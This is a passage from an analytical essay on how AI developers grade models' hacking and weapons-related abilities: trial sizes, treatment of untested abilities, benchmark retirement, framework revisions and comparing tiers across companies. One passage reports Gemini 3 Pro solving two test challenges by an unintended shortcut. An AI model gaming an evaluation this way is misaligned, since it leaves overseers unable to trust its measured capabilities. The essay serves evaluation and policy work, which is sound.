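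Tiers that depend on the user's skill need tests on people. The Forum describes controlled trials, which usually assign participants at random to work with or without the model. If 2% of beginners succeed without a model and 6% with one, a trial would need about 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer that wanted a separate trial for every tier and every class of target would soon run out of time and volunteers. It could define only a few such tiers, or run trials only after less demanding tests suggest that the model might cross a threshold.

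### A rule for missing evidence

The software model's grade depends on how the developer treats an ability it hasn't tested. If an untested ability counts as absent, the model stays in the lower tier when the rule requires both, and the developer has a reason never to build a test plant. If it counts as present, the developer has a reason to run the test, because the model might fail and get a lower grade.

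Several companies take the cautious approach in at least some cases. If Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards accordingly. It did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, until it concluded from further analysis that the model was below that level. OpenAI used the same reasoning about Astra in August 2026. Under its rules, Meta provisionally rates a model High if it passes the simple cyber challenges, and will not release it in that form until the harder tests are complete.

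Water-plant tests are scarce, so if every model without one went into the top tier, most models might stay there for years and people would learn little from the tier. Meta's approach is better because it gives a model the provisional grade only after a simpler test has shown some reason for concern. A developer should also specify in advance what evidence would remove that grade. For the software model, this could be repeated failure inside a simulated plant network, despite having enough time and industrial documentation.

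### Revising tests and tiers

Gemini 3 Pro's result on the older challenges shows how quickly a test can become too easy. Google DeepMind had expected this and built the harder set in advance. Microsoft's rule for its screening benchmarks is that the best models should typically score below 70%. Under this rule, Microsoft would retire a benchmark while it can still measure some improvement, whereas a company that waits for a perfect score may have no replacement ready.

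Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind all plan to review their frameworks at least once a year, but models' hacking ability can change a lot in that time. A rule based on models' scores, like Microsoft's, will take effect sooner than one based on a fixed schedule.

Revising a framework can also make grades harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company then revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold. The revision may be justified, but readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the new framework. The company could show this by grading the older model under the new framework.

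Better defences require a different kind of revision. A developer could keep one set of test targets unchanged and update another each year. For weakly protected utilities, it would need outside evidence, such as a government survey of exposed controllers, before lowering a model's tier. It should also put a date on the grade, because a tier that depends partly on other people's security can become wrong even if the model doesn't change.

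### Comparing developers

Companies use the same names for different tiers. The utility model could be High at Microsoft and "moderate or lower" on Meta's example tests, while Google DeepMind has no cyber tier called High. A customer or regulator who saw only the names might think the companies had found different abilities in the same model.

Developers also give models different tools and prompts, which the Forum warns makes their results hard to compare. The number of attempts differs too. Meta's measure uses ten, while Google DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would solve a challenge about 18% of the time with ten attempts and about 98% of the time with 200.

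Scoring rules also matter. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google DeepMind counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them the intended way, but a stricter grader would have reported nine.

Companies could keep their own tiers and still make the evidence comparable by publishing the success rate and cost per attempt, along with the tools and time they allowed. Meta has already committed to describing the time and resources it spends on tests and to reporting results for comparable models. If an outside body such as AISI also ran the same tests on every company's models under the same conditions, a regulator could work out where each model would fall on the other companies' scales.
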